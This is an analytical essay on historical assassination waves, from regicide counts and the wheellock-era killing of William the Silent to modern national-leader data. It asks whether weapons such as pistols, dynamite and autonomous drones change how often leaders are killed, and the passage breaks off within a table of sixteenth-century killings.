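# Past assassination waves and what they suggest about autonomous drones

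## What is an assassination wave, and how could a new weapon cause one?

Assassination is the deliberate killing of a prominent person for a political or public reason, by an individual, a group or a state. Ancient examples include the killings of Philip II of Macedon by a bodyguard and of Julius Caesar by a group of senators in 44 BCE. An assassination wave is a period in which attempts across several countries rise well above the level before and after. The best-known candidate ran from 1878 to 1914, when anarchists and other revolutionaries attacked monarchs, presidents and ministers on both sides of the Atlantic. Some carried revolvers and others dynamite, and later writers have often argued from this that more leaders die when ordinary people can obtain and hide better weapons. The same argument is now made about small drones, but whether the past supports it depends a good deal on what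 one counts.

Specialists do not agree on what an assassination is. *Killing in the Name of the State* (Trenta and Avramov, 2026) found no accepted definition of state-sponsored assassination, and attributed this partly to efforts to redraw definitions to justify what states do. It defines the term as the killing, or attempted killing, of a prominent individual whom a state has selected for political reasons, in the absence of a declared war. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Assassination in the Law of War* that in wartime the word means only killing by treachery, for instance by an attacker who pretends to surrender. Under that definition, a soldier who sneaks into the enemy camp at night and stabs the general is not an assassin. These distinctions matter for deciding whether a killing was lawful, but they are poorly suited to measuring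 how often leaders are killed, because whether a death was counted could depend on a dispute over whether there was a war at the time.

Targeted killing is a state's killing of a chosen individual outside any court process. Alston's *Statement of U.N. Special Rapporteur on U.S. Targeted Killings Without Due Process* (2010) also limits the term to states and their agents, while *Targeted killings*, an entry in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook, extends it to organized armed groups. The term overlaps with assassination, and the US-Israeli operation that killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on February 28, 2026 fits both terms. Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta argue in Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026) that the United States adopted the newer term, targeted killing, after the September 11 attacks, and that the new name helped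 make the practice routine.

Just Security, citing the journalist Ronen Bergman, puts the number of Israeli "targeted killing" operations since the country's founding at more than 2,300. It is more practical to tally such operations separately from the murders of kings and presidents, because a combined count would mostly reflect Israeli policy.

### Attempts, lethality and annual risk

A count of deaths mixes up how often people attack leaders and how often the attacks succeed. To separate them, call an attempt serious if the attacker actually used the weapon, whether or not the target died. A shot that misses counts; a plot that the police break up a week earlier does not. Lethality is then the share of serious attempts in which the target dies. The number of leaders also changes from century to century, so the unit of exposure is the leader-year, one leader in office for one year. Fifty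 leaders over a decade make 500 leader-years. The chance that a given leader is assassinated in a given year follows:

**annual risk = serious attempts per leader-year × lethality**

The attempts term has parts of its own:

**serious attempts per leader-year = people who want to kill the leader × share of them who try × share of those whom nobody stops beforehand**

A conspiracy counts as one would-be killer. Grievance and ideology mostly determine how many people want a leader dead. The share who try depends on nerve, access to a weapon and the chance of escaping alive. Informers, police and guards affect the share who are not stopped. Historians can usually count serious attempts, at least against well-known rulers, but they can almost never count the people who wanted a ruler dead and never tried. Police files record only some of the plots that came to nothing. Historians can therefore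 often tell that attempts rose, but not which of these three factors changed.

### Three weapons

The concealable pistol reached Europe's gentry and its assassins in the first half of the sixteenth century. Earlier handguns needed a burning cord to fire, but the wheellock made its own spark, so a person could carry one loaded under a cloak. In 1536 an unknown gunman killed Robert Pakington, an English member of Parliament, in London. This was perhaps the first political assassination with a firearm. In 1584 Balthasar Gérard shot William the Silent, the leader of the Dutch revolt. Most pistols of that age fired one shot before reloading, while the repeating revolver, which went into mass production in 1836, fired several. Concealment affects the share of attackers who are stopped, and repeat fire affects lethality because an attacker who misses can shoot again.

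Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. It was powerful for its size and stable enough to ship and sell. Rapoport, in *The Four Waves of Rebel Terror and September 11*, calls it the weapon of choice for the male terrorist of the late nineteenth century, because a bomb usually killed the thrower too, which proved that he was no ordinary criminal. If that is right, dynamite may have attracted people who sought martyrdom while deterring those who hoped to survive, so it is not obvious whether it raised or lowered the share of people who attempted assassination. Its effect on lethality is not obvious either, because a bomb needs less aim than a pistol but can kill a coachman and several bystanders and leave the targeted minister alive.

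Drones, or uncrewed aircraft, have come to leaders' attention in two forms. The first is the large armed drone, which only a well-equipped state could run. The United States used these after 2001 to kill al-Qaida leaders around the world (Michigan Public, 2026). The second is the small battery-powered quadcopter. Noahpinion's *The future of war is bizarre and terrifying* credits better lithium-ion batteries for making these machines cheap and hard to see, and the title of Reason's *How drones went from tools of the powerful* (2026) ends with "to weapons of the masses".

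Drones also differ in how they are controlled, whatever their size or price. A person steers a remotely piloted drone over a data link. An autonomous drone can find, choose or follow a target without a person steering it at that moment, so one aircraft can be remotely piloted for most of a flight and autonomous for the rest. A drone that can only follow a moving person whom a pilot has already picked out meets this definition, though it is far less capable than the machines in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, which search for a particular face on their own. Both remotely piloted and autonomous drones let an attacker stay away from the scene, which could raise the share of would-be attackers who try. A remotely piloted drone still ties the attack to a live link and a pilot, and defenders can look for both.

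### How a weapon can change one number and leave the total alone

The figures in this table are invented. The baseline assumes that each leader has ten would-be killers a year, one in fifty of them makes an attempt, the authorities stop nine in ten of those attempts, and a quarter of serious attempts kill the leader.

| Case | Would-be killers per leader | Share who try | Share whom nobody stops | Serious attempts per leader-year | Lethality | Annual risk |
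|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2% | 10% | 0.02 | 25% | 0.5% |
| Deadlier weapon | 10 | 2% | 10% | 0.02 | 50% | 1% |
| Deadlier weapon, better guarding | 10 | 2% | 5% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Easier but clumsier weapon | 10 | 4% | 10% | 0.04 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Old weapon, political crisis | 20 | 2% | 10% | 0.04 | 25% | 1% |

If a deadlier weapon doubles the risk of assassination, and guards then learn to stop half of the attackers who would otherwise get through, the risk returns to its original level. But leaders who held office before the guards adapted faced twice that risk, and the state has to keep paying for the extra protection. Anyone who compared only the risk at the beginning and the end would miss both effects and conclude that the weapon had made no difference.

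With the easier but clumsier weapon, attacks double but deaths stay the same. If this happened in several countries at once, it would be an assassination wave by the definition above, and newspapers would certainly call it one, but no leader would be more likely to die. The political crisis and the deadlier weapon cause equal numbers of deaths. We can only tell them apart by counting failed attempts too, because only the crisis doubles the number of attempts.

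The factors also affect one another. Heavy security may deter less committed attackers, so that attempts become fewer but more lethal because the remaining attackers are more capable. It may also shift attacks to less protected targets. Mid-ranking officials, who had little protection, were often the most vulnerable in the twentieth-century campaigns that the historian Simon Ball describes in *Death to Order* (2025). The risk could therefore fall for presidents while rising for judges and mayors.

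### Why a run of famous killings is not yet a higher rate

Several prominent political figures were killed in 2025 and 2026. *Assassination and the Making of the Modern World* (Ware, 2026), a review of Ball's book, lists two American assassinations in 2025, those of Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and the commentator Charlie Kirk. Khamenei and much of Iran's leadership were killed later. The summary of the South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026) refers to "a new paradigm in international relations".

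These attacks may be a wave. But Hortman and Kirk did not lead countries, so their deaths don't belong in a count of national leaders, and the Iranian deaths came from a single military campaign, so they are closer to one event than to many. The shooting of Donald Trump in July 2024 was plainly a serious attempt, but it falls outside a count of leaders in office because he was then a former president.

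The other difficulty is that the number of killings varies by chance. Among 100 leaders at the invented starting risk of 0.5 percent a year, an average of five would be assassinated in a decade. If the killings are independent of one another, the standard formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution) gives eight or more deaths in about 13 percent of decades, and two or fewer in about 12 percent. A decade with two killings followed by a decade with eight would look like a fourfold increase in danger, but could occur with no change in danger.

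Larger tallies have their own problems. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Causes and Impact of Political Assassinations*, by the political scientist Arie Perliger, draws on 758 attacks worldwide between 1946 and early 2013 and reports a dramatic rise from the early 1970s. The number of governments also grew considerably in that time, so there were more people to attack. Only 17 percent of the assassinations were of heads of state. The data set includes only attacks in which the target died, so it cannot show whether attackers became more numerous or more deadly.

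The word "wave" also carries assumptions from the study of terrorism. Rapoport, a political scientist, made it common there by dividing the period since about 1880 into Anarchist, Anti-Colonial, New Left and Religious waves, the earlier ones lasting roughly forty years each. In his scheme, a shared revolutionary impulse is part of the definition of a wave. Applying that definition to assassinations would rule out in advance that a new weapon could cause a wave. Rasler and Thompson (2009), in *Looking for Waves of Terrorism*, found wave-like patterns in incidents of international terrorism, but their data cover 1968 to 2004 and so leave out the anarchists. Millington (2024) argues in *Bad history* that scholars should drop the model, chiefly because Rapoport never properly explained what a generation is or why it should last forty years.

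Waves of terrorism also don't always coincide with waves of assassination. By Rapoport's own account, most anti-colonial groups after the First World War decided that killing prominent people did their cause more harm than good, and attacked the police and the army instead.

### Weapons, or politics and policing?

Ian Welsh's blog essay *The Age Of Assassination* makes the popular claim that drones are opening a new age of assassination. Welsh argues that effective pistols led to a period with many more assassinations, and that effective portable bombs then made assassins more effective still. Drone technology is simple enough for a good mechanic, Welsh argues, so it will spread from states to their enemies, and more and more drones will be autonomous and therefore immune to jamming.

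Welsh gives no counts. The only historical victim in the essay, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, is a poor example of the bomb's effect. On the morning of June 28, 1914, a conspirator's bomb failed to hurt him, and Gavrilo Princip then killed him with a pistol. Concealable pistols were almost four centuries old by then. Ball treats the same murder as the beginning of a new age of assassination. Because two writers can place one death at such different points in their histories, the ages need a firmer basis than famous victims.

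A more careful version of the claim appears in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. In this version, a weapon's performance matters less than the open technological revolution it comes from, which gives many people new tools and changes society. On this view, drones, 3D printers and artificial intelligence are today's equivalents of dynamite. The relevant date would then be when a weapon became common, possibly decades after its invention.

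Another view is that politics and policing determine how often assassinations happen, and that assassins use whatever weapon is available. The Combating Terrorism Center's study found that assassinations were more likely where the state restricts political competition and society is polarized and fragmented. Heads of state were most at risk in autocracies without clear rules of succession, where one death can change the most. Rapoport gives two main reasons for the timing of the anarchist wave: Russian writers had developed a doctrine of terror, and the telegraph, mass newspapers and railways had arrived. Neither the study nor Rapoport includes dynamite among these factors. The anti-colonial groups' change of targets also supports this view, because their guns and explosives were at least as good as the anarchists'.

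Rapoport writes that every state the anarchist wave touched transformed its police in response, and that plain-clothes forces able to infiltrate underground groups date from then. Ball argues in *Has 2026 Changed the World of Assassination?* that intelligence work still matters. Israel made its main strikes on Iran's leaders from crewed aircraft, while Russia and Ukraine have kept killing each other's officials mostly with small arms and car bombs, but all these campaigns involved years of intelligence work that only a committed state can sustain. This is good evidence about states that hunt guarded people, but much weaker evidence about a lone attacker and a lightly guarded target, which is the case that worries Welsh.

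If weapons set the rate of assassination, attempts or lethality should rise as a weapon spreads, in stable countries as well as troubled ones, and stay high for as long as people can get it. If politics and policing set the rate, attacks should cluster where a regime is in trouble, whatever the weapon, and should fall when the police adapt or the cause loses its appeal. Revolvers and dynamite still existed after 1914, so any decline after that date needs another explanation, though the weapons may still have helped start the rise.

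## How often have leaders been killed, and with what weapons?

Telling whether a weapon raised the rate of assassinations requires the same kind of count from before and after it spread. Chroniclers nearly always recorded how a king died, so scholars have been able to count the violent deaths of European monarchs from about AD 600 to 1800. A separate count covers national leaders worldwide from 1875 to 2004 and includes failed attacks. But the revolver and dynamite both came into use in the 75 years between the two counts.

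### Monarchs, 600 to 1800

The criminologist Manuel Eisner traced the deaths of 1,513 rulers in 45 European monarchies for *Killing Kings* (2011). According to a summary by his university, Cambridge, accidents, battles and killings caused 22 percent of the deaths, including 15 percent from murder alone. The murder rate was about 10 per 1,000 years of rule, or 1 percent a year. Eisner points out that this exceeds the threshold for "major combat" among soldiers in a modern war.

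The murder rate fell steeply over the period the average covers. Darwinian Conservatism's *The Evolutionary Psychology of Lex Rex* (2025), a blog essay that retells Eisner's findings, gives a rate of 2,500 murders per 100,000 years in office for the seventh century and about 200 for the eighteenth, or annual risks of 2.5 percent and 0.2 percent. Over fifteen years, a king had nearly a one-in-three chance of being murdered at the seventh-century rate and about a 3 percent chance at the eighteenth-century rate. Even in the eighteenth century, the annual risk was more than a hundred times that of a resident of Western Europe today.

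*The Decline of Regicide and the Rise of European Monarchy* (Bagge 2019) also traces a decline in the killing of kings from the Carolingians, Charlemagne's dynasty, to the early modern period.

Eisner places a significant part of the decline before 1200, when European assassins had no firearms. By the time concealable pistols arrived in the sixteenth century, the risk had been falling for hundreds of years, and a decline of that size could easily hide a modest increase caused by pistols. A list of monarchs may also omit some of the most relevant victims. William the Silent, whom Gérard shot in 1584, led a revolt and governed provinces but was not a king.

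Eisner found that the most common motive for killing a ruler was succession. In 969, for instance, the wife and chief general of the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II killed him in his bedroom, and the general took the crown. Killings by neighboring rulers were the next most common, followed by killings over personal grievances. Killings by outsiders were the least common. In 1172 a member of a Venetian mob stabbed the doge, and in 1354 a "maniac" killed Yusuf I of Granada at prayer.

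But people who worry about pistols, bombs or drones are thinking of attacks by outsiders. Relatives and generals already had access to the monarch and had little need for an easily hidden weapon. The long decline is therefore probably mostly a decline in murder among rivals, and killings by strangers could have become more common after 1500 without showing in the total. Eisner notes that regicides inspired by ideology continued into the early twentieth century.

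Eisner also found that a king ran a higher risk of being murdered if his predecessor, or the ruler before that, had been murdered. He suggests that these runs of killings were part of long civil wars and feuds. Norway and Northumbria were two of the worst places. Royal murders clustered centuries before pistols were available, so a cluster is weak evidence that a new weapon is responsible. And when one killing makes the next more likely, the number of killings per decade varies more than the Poisson formula predicts.

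### Did stronger states make rulers safer?

Eisner attributes the fall to laws that settled how power changed hands, which made murder a less appealing route to power. He adds that the divine right of kings made deposing a monarch a sacrilege. That doctrine became influential only from the reign of James I, in the early seventeenth century, so it cannot explain the early part of the fall.

Baten, Keywood and Wamser (2021), in *Territorial State Capacity and Elite Violence from the 6th to the 19th century*, tested a related idea, that rulers were safer in stronger states. They extended Eisner's list to 4,066 European rulers between 500 and 1900, including dukes, popes, doges and counts who governed with some independence. For 348 of these they had no evidence about the cause of death. Among the rest, the share killed depends on how one treats the doubtful cases:

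| Definition of regicide | Rulers killed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear assassinations only | 442 | 11.9% |
| Adding poisonings, deaths in prison and other suspicious deaths | 624 | 16.8% |
| Adding deaths in battle | 842 | 22.7% |

Baten and colleagues use the middle definition, under which 182 of the 624 deaths (29 percent) are suspicious deaths rather than certain killings. The trend over time is similar under all three definitions.

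Comparable tax records do not exist for the early Middle Ages, so the researchers measured a state's strength by the percentage its territory grew or shrank over a century. They reasoned that a state able to hold or add land could also raise money and soldiers. In the 21 cases after 1500 that they could check against tax estimates, states that gained territory tended to collect more tax per person.

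They then compare each state with itself in other centuries and remove changes that affected all of Europe at once. When a state's territorial growth was one standard deviation higher, the share of its rulers who were murdered was about 5.5 percentage points lower, a large difference given the average of 17 percent. Proxies for income, such as the share of people living in towns, made no detectable difference. In one version of the analysis, a change in a country's majority religion was associated with a share about 11 points higher, with France and England during the Reformation among the strongest examples. Concealable pistols came into use in the same century, so it is hard to separate the effect of the weapon from that of the religious conflict.

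Taxes may have kept kings alive by paying for police, but Baten and colleagues caution that the cause could also run the other way. Nobles who kept killing one another could not trust each other enough to build an army or a treasury together, and a ruler's death could tempt a neighbor to seize land. A lost war could also cost a ruler both his territory and his life. Baten and colleagues think several of these processes may have operated at once, but say they cannot tell which mattered most.

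The relationship also comes mainly from the tenth to the fifteenth centuries. No relationship appears before then, and after 1500 it is weaker and depends mostly on Austria, whose Habsburg rulers were unusually good at acquiring land by marriage. The result is therefore weak evidence that a strong state protected its ruler in the centuries when assassins carried pistols.

### National leaders since 1875

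The best evidence on weapons comes from two economists who were studying something else. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, wanted to know what an assassination does to a country. Leaders who die by assassination often govern countries that are already in trouble, so a comparison with calm countries would mislead. Instead they compared places where an attack killed the leader with places where the leader survived one, on the grounds that luck largely decides between the two. (They found that the successful killing of an autocrat led, on average, to a lasting move toward democracy.)

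"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" uses newspaper reports to list 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, including the failed ones. In 251 of them the attacker actually used the weapon, which makes them serious attempts. Fifty-nine leaders died, so about 24 percent of serious attempts were fatal.

| Weapon | Share of attempts | Lethality when used | Implied deaths per 100 attempts |
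|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 55% | 31% | 17 |
| Explosives | 31% | 7% | 2 |
| Knives | 8% | 21% | 2 |

The last column multiplies the other two. It is probably slightly too high, because it assumes the attacker used the weapon in every attempt, but the proportions should be about right. Guns killed about eight leaders for every one killed by a bomb. But explosives caused far more bystander casualties, so they were much more dangerous to the people around a leader than their low lethality suggests.

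Some of the difference between 31 and 7 percent may reflect the difficulty of the target. A person who reaches a president with a knife has already got past the guards, while a bomber may have chosen a bomb because the leader was too well protected to approach. The table does not show how the same attackers would have fared with different weapons.

Bombs nevertheless became more common over the period. Jones and Olken suggest that this may be because attackers are safer when they trigger a bomb remotely. If they are right, some would-be killers accepted a much less lethal weapon for a better chance of surviving. As with the easier but clumsier weapon in the invented example, the net effect on annual risk could go either way. The same tradeoff might appeal to someone considering a drone.

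### Fewer attempts per leader

Jones and Olken put the annual risk of assassination near 1 percent in the 1910s and below 0.3 percent by 2004. Lethality stayed near 25 percent. Dividing risk by lethality gives the number of serious attempts:

- 1910s: 1% ÷ 25% = 4 serious attempts per 100 leader-years
- 2004: 0.3% ÷ 25% = 1.2 serious attempts per 100 leader-years

So leaders became safer because fewer people attacked each of them, while attacks remained about as likely to succeed. If attempts had stayed at the level of the 1910s, the share that killed the leader would have had to fall to 7.5 percent to reduce the risk as much.

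The decline in each leader's risk is easy to overlook because the number of countries grew so much that assassinations remained about as frequent. The world had perhaps 50 national leaders in the 1910s and about 190 in 2004. An annual risk of 1 percent among 50 leaders produces an average of one assassination every two years, and a risk of 0.3 percent among 190 produces slightly more.

The figure for the 1910s is also uncertain. With 50 leaders, a 1 percent annual risk means about five deaths in a decade. Under a Poisson model, five or more deaths would still occur in about 11 percent of decades if the true annual risk were 0.5 percent, and in about 2 percent if it were 0.3 percent. Leaders probably became safer over the century, but their risk may have fallen by less than a factor of three.

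Steady lethality is odd because handguns, rifles and explosives all improved a great deal between 1875 and 2004. Better guarding, better medicine or both may have offset the improvement. James Garfield died eleven weeks after being shot in 1881, whereas Ronald Reagan survived a bullet in the lung a century later. The shift toward bombs would also have held the average down. If bombs went from 20 to 40 percent of serious attempts and guns made up the rest, lethality would drop from about 26 to 21 percent even if neither weapon became more or less lethal.

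Newspapers are an imperfect source for failed attempts. The murder of a national leader makes the news almost anywhere, but a shot that missed the president of a small republic in 1880 may not have. If reporters missed a third of the failures in the early decades, then 4 reported attempts per 100 leader-years, one of them fatal, would mean about 5.5 actual attempts and a lethality of 18 percent rather than 25. Attempts would then have fallen by more than the reported figures suggest, and attackers would have become more deadly. The annual risk would not change, because it depends only on deaths.

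A count of attempts also can't show why they became rarer. Permanent protection was growing, and Al Majalla's *State assassinations* notes that the Secret Service began guarding American presidents full-time in 1902. But the number of serious attempts would fall whether guards were stopping attackers at the gate or a movement was losing its followers.

### Whom the lists leave out

Between 1894 and 1901, as Al Majalla recounts, anarchists killed the French and American presidents, Spain's prime minister, Italy's king and the Austrian empress. The assassins stabbed the French president, Sadi Carnot, and Empress Elisabeth and shot the other three, so none of the five died by dynamite.

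Jones and Olken count only the most powerful figure in each country. Their list leaves out Carnot and King Umberto I of Italy, because others in their countries held more power, and Elisabeth, who was the emperor's wife. It also leaves out Archduke Franz Ferdinand, who was only the heir to a throne when Princip shot him.

This rule is sensible for studying what happens when a government loses its leader. It suits a study of assassins less well, because the anarchists chose some of the people it leaves out for their symbolic rank. Adding those victims would raise the number of killings counted before the First World War. But the leader-years would then also have to include every other figurehead, consort and heir, most of whom died of natural causes, so the effect on the annual risk is hard to guess.

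The two long counts also treat rivals differently, so one cannot simply combine them. Eisner includes kings whose generals or brothers killed them to take the throne, while Jones and Olken exclude coups. The murder of Nikephoros II would probably meet Eisner's criteria but not Jones and Olken's.

The annual risk of being killed rises fivefold between the two counts, from 0.2 percent for eighteenth-century monarchs to 1 percent for national leaders in the 1910s. Welsh's theory of assassination would predict such a rise, since the revolver and dynamite arrived in between. Excluding killings by rivals from Eisner's count would make the rise steeper still. But the later count covers the whole world, including many young republics where power changed hands violently, and adding them must account for some of the rise.

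### The years between 1800 and 1875

Baten and colleagues treat the nineteenth century as a single block and count only deaths. By then the share of rulers killed had declined toward 5 percent in Western and Central Europe but stayed well above 10 percent in the East, with no sign of a sudden jump in either region. In Italy, however, the share rose strongly, which they attribute to assassinations during the struggle for unification. Their explanation is political, although Italian conspirators could also get better weapons by then.

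The United States has a continuous count of attacks that starts before revolvers were mass-produced. Government Executive's *Attacks on Presidents* (2008) reports a Congressional Research Service count of 15 attacks on presidents, presidents-elect and candidates, five of them fatal. The history site Bunk dates the attacks from 1835 to 2005 and names the dead as Abraham Lincoln, Garfield, William McKinley, John F. Kennedy and Robert F. Kennedy. A rifle killed John F. Kennedy and handguns killed the others. The July 2024 shooting of Trump was the sixteenth attack. Five deaths in 16 attacks is 31 percent, the same lethality that Jones and Olken found for guns.

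Four of the five were sitting presidents. Four deaths over the 170 years from 1835 to 2005 make an annual risk of 2.4 percent, which belongs with the seventh century:

| Leaders | Period | Annual risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European monarchs | Seventh century | 2.5% | Darwinian Conservatism |
| European monarchs | 600–1800, average | 1% | University of Cambridge |
| European monarchs | Eighteenth century | 0.2% | Darwinian Conservatism |
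| National leaders | 1910s | About 1% | Jones and Olken |
| National leaders | 2004 | Below 0.3% | Jones and Olken |
| US presidents | 1835–2005 | 2.4% | Calculated from Bunk |

The American figure is uncertain because it rests on only four deaths, and the usual 95 percent range runs from about 0.6 to 6 percent. No president has been assassinated since 1963, but this is weak evidence that the Secret Service has reduced the risk. Even if the risk had stayed at 2.4 percent a year, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of 63 years without a death. Attempts have continued. Government Executive reported in 2008 that four of the previous six presidents had been victims or targets.

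One country's record is too small to show how the revolver affected assassinations. Measuring its effect would require a count of failed and successful attacks on many rulers between 1800 and 1875, using the same rules as counts of later attacks.

### Where leaders were most at risk after 1945

In *Sic semper tyrannis?* (2006), Zaryab Iqbal and Christopher Zorn looked for conditions that predict the killing of a head of state, using data from 1946 to 2000. They describe earlier work as a handful of case studies that stressed how unusual each murder was. They found that repressive leaders run a greater risk, but less so if they hold a great deal of power. Weak, repressive leaders outside democracies are most at risk.

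Perliger (2015), in *The Rationale of Political Assassinations*, the full report on the Combating Terrorism Center's data, says the Center's finding about autocracies without succession rules holds only when the leader has significant power. The two studies reach opposite conclusions about power. A strong ruler is a more valuable target, but a weak one may have enemies who can reach him. Both studies count only deaths, so they can't show whether strong dictators attract fewer attacks or survive more of them. They agree that the rules of succession matter, as Eisner thought they did for medieval kings.

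The Combating Terrorism Center counts 758 attacks, with 920 perpetrators and 954 victims, not including bystanders. If 17 percent of the attacks were on heads of state, that is about 130 attacks in 67 years, more than twice the 59 deaths that Jones and Olken found in 130 years. Coups may explain much of the gap, along with presidents and monarchs who were not their country's most powerful figure. The number of leaders killed since the Second World War can therefore differ by a factor of three or more, depending on the definition.

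The sources also seem to differ on weapons. Perliger reports that assassins almost always prefer basic firearms, and that the few cases involving car bombs and similar methods came mostly from developing countries. Jones and Olken found explosives in nearly a third of attempts. Both can be right, because the Center's data include only attacks that killed their target, and most bombings failed to do so. In Jones and Olken's figures, explosives account for only about a tenth of the leaders who died, so counting only deaths understates how often assassins used bombs.

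The regional pattern fits the political explanation fairly well. In South Asia, 76 percent of the assassinations took place after the mid-1980s, which the Center links to instability during and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In Eastern Europe, more than 85 percent came after 1995, during the transition to democracy. Both regions had pistols long before then, but guns became easier to get in both at about the time of these killings, so the weapon could still have played some part.

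Elections and civil wars also raise the danger of assassination. *The Role of Civil Wars and Elections in Inducing Political Assassinations* (Perliger, 2017) examines both over the same period. Jon Grinspan, a curator at the Smithsonian, similarly observes that political violence in the United States has tended to come with close elections, high turnout and frequent changes of the party in power.

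Perliger found that attackers almost never target legislators in democracies, but his data end in early 2013 and the finding looks weaker now. A man with a gun and a knife killed the British member of Parliament Jo Cox in 2016, a man with a knife killed her colleague David Amess in 2021, and a gunman has since killed Hortman in Minnesota.

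## Did the concealable pistol make rulers less safe?

The murder rate of European kings was falling long before the pistol appeared, so any modest effect of the pistol would be hard to see in the totals. Another way to look for an effect is to check, attack by attack, whether would-be assassins chose pistols when they could get them and whether pistols worked better than knives.

The owner of a wheellock could wind its mechanism with a key in advance and then carry the gun loaded, as Stedelijk Museum Breda's *The murder* explains. He could also fire it with one hand. These features suited assassins as well as light cavalry, who were among the gun's early users. Crossbows and older guns did not allow the same surprise at close quarters.

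Assassins could already conceal daggers. The biblical Ehud, whom sixteenth-century writers held up as a model for killers of tyrants, hid a short sword under his clothes. Stewart (2005), in *Murder made easy*, grants that the pistol was quicker than a dagger and easier to hide. This seems to overstate the pistol's advantage, since a dagger is slimmer, needs no loading and cannot misfire. The pistol's clear advantages were that it worked from a few paces away and took less strength to use.

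### The attacks on William of Orange

William of Orange (William the Silent) led the Dutch revolt against Philip II of Spain. In 1580 Philip outlawed him in an edict that, according to the Rijksmuseum's *William of Orange*, made him "a walking target". HistoryNet puts the reward for killing him at 25,000 ducats. After that, William mostly stayed inside his palace in Antwerp, according to Welch of the Warfare History Network.

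The first attacker to reach William of Orange had not originally planned to use a pistol. *Balthazar Gerards. Moordenaar en martelaar* (Bosma, 1983) traces the plot to Gaspar Anastro, a Spanish merchant in Antwerp who was close to bankruptcy. Anastro had heard that the Spanish king would pay 80,000 ducats for the killing, and a third of that would have cleared his debts. He did not intend to risk his own life, and his bookkeeper refused to do it, so he persuaded Jean Jaureguy, a clerk of about twenty, that the killing would serve the king and the church. They chose a dagger, then changed to a pistol, perhaps because Jaureguy was clumsy, although he had never handled a gun and needed lessons.

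On March 18, 1582, Jaureguy shot William in the head from less than a meter away. The ball entered near the right ear and came out through the left cheek without hitting the jaw, the tongue or an artery. The pistol burst in Jaureguy's hand, and William's guards and dinner companions killed him on the spot. Two weeks later the wound reopened, and for a fortnight servants took turns holding it closed with a thumb. William recovered in early May.

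On July 10, 1584, Balthasar Gérard shot him in the chest at his headquarters in Delft, and William died almost at once. Guards caught Gérard, and the Dutch authorities executed him. Between the two shootings, Bosma records three other people who planned to kill William:

| Date | Plotter | Intended weapon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1582 | Jean Jaureguy | Dagger, then pistol | Wounded William |
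| Early 1583 | Pedro Ordoño | Dagger | Antwerp authorities grew suspicious and arrested him |
| Early 1583 | Hans Hansz | Gunpowder, muskets or a blade | A confidant informed on him |
| Spring 1584 | Captain Gott | Poison | Told William of the plot himself |
| July 1584 | Balthasar Gérard | Pistol | Killed William |

A sixth case, that of Nicolas Salcedo in July 1582, probably rests on a false confession under torture.

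Both serious attempts involved a pistol, but that doesn't show that pistols worked better than other weapons, because none of the other plotters got as far as using one. Their plots failed for reasons unrelated to weapons. Ordoño attracted suspicion, Hansz talked to the wrong man and Gott changed sides. Gérard, by contrast, worked alone for years and told nobody, which Bosma thinks made him especially dangerous. It would have been no easier to stop him beforehand if he had carried a knife.

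The edict probably did more than the wheellock to multiply William's enemies. Anastro wanted the money, Ordoño negotiated with Philip in person, and Gott offered his services to the Spanish while he was their prisoner. Gérard's motives are less clear. Dillinger (2021), in *Early Modern Terrorists and Nineteenth-Century Historians*, calls him a bounty-hunting volunteer and a radical Catholic, and finds no reliable proof that he met Spanish officials before the assassination. Bosma thinks the reward was a secondary motive. Philip gave Gérard's family an estate as the reward.

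### Did William's death begin a new kind of threat?

The historian Lisa Jardine argued in *The Awful End of Prince William the Silent* (2005) that the concealable pistol made rulers less safe. The book's subtitle calls William's killing the first assassination of a head of state with a handgun. In Jardine's account, rulers could no longer meet strangers safely once anyone could hide a loaded weapon that was ready to fire. She wrote that the pistol became "an emblem for the utter impossibility of keeping the sovereign secure". She also thought that William's death changed the course of European history.

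Douglas accepts both claims in *The First Shot Heard Around the World*. He describes alarm in the courts of Europe and a surge of laws, surveillance and arrests in England to protect Elizabeth I. He adds that small concealed weapons later killed three American presidents.

Other reviewers were less convinced, though they disagreed about which part was wrong. In a 2005 review for the Independent, McLynn rejects the political claim, arguing that Elizabeth sent troops to the Netherlands in 1585 because her policy of setting France against Spain had failed, and that the Spanish Armada of 1588 had many other causes. But McLynn agrees with Jardine that the handgun held "terrible consequences for rulers". Stewart doubts that the weapon mattered much, because assassination has always been a hazard of high office and "every age uses the weapons it has to hand". From the Heart of Europe's *November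 Books 9) The Awful End of William the Silent* points out that the killing was the second pistol attack on William in just over two years, so the method was hardly new.

Jardine's claim that William of Orange, killed in 1584, was the first head of state assassinated with a handgun is correct, but only because of its careful wording. Prominent men had been dying by gunshot for two decades. François, Duke of Guise, the leading Catholic commander in France, was killed with a pistol in 1563, but he was not a head of state. In 1570 James Hamilton shot the Earl of Moray, who was ruling Scotland as regent for the infant James VI, but he used a long gun. History Collection's *10 Assassins and Their Victims in Europe and America* calls Moray's death the first assassination by firearm, which is wrong by at least seven years.

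The fear at Elizabeth's court was real, but it is poor evidence of how much danger she was in. Stewart notes Jardine's remark that part of William Herle's job as one of Elizabeth's agents was to heighten anxiety about what might happen if agents like him missed a threat. Elizabeth also had good reason to be afraid whatever the weapon, because Philip II of Spain, who had put a price on William of Orange's head, was her enemy too.

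### Pistols and knives, 1560–1630

William's death belongs to a cluster. Adamson, in *Pistol Politics*, suggests that the thirty or so years on either side of 1600 might almost be called the "Age of Assassination". These are ten of the best-known killings in France, Britain and the Netherlands (Huguenots were French Protestants):

| Year | Victim | Killer | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1563 | François, Duke of Guise | Jean de Poltrot, a Huguenot | Pistol |
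| 1567 | Lord Darnley, husband of Mary, Queen of Scots | Scottish nobles | Gunpowder, though he probably died of suffocation |
| 1570 | Earl of Moray, regent of Scotland | James Hamilton, a supporter of Mary | Long gun |
| 1572 | Gaspard de Coligny, Huguenot leader | Men serving the next Duke of Guise | Blades, two days after a gunshot wounded him |
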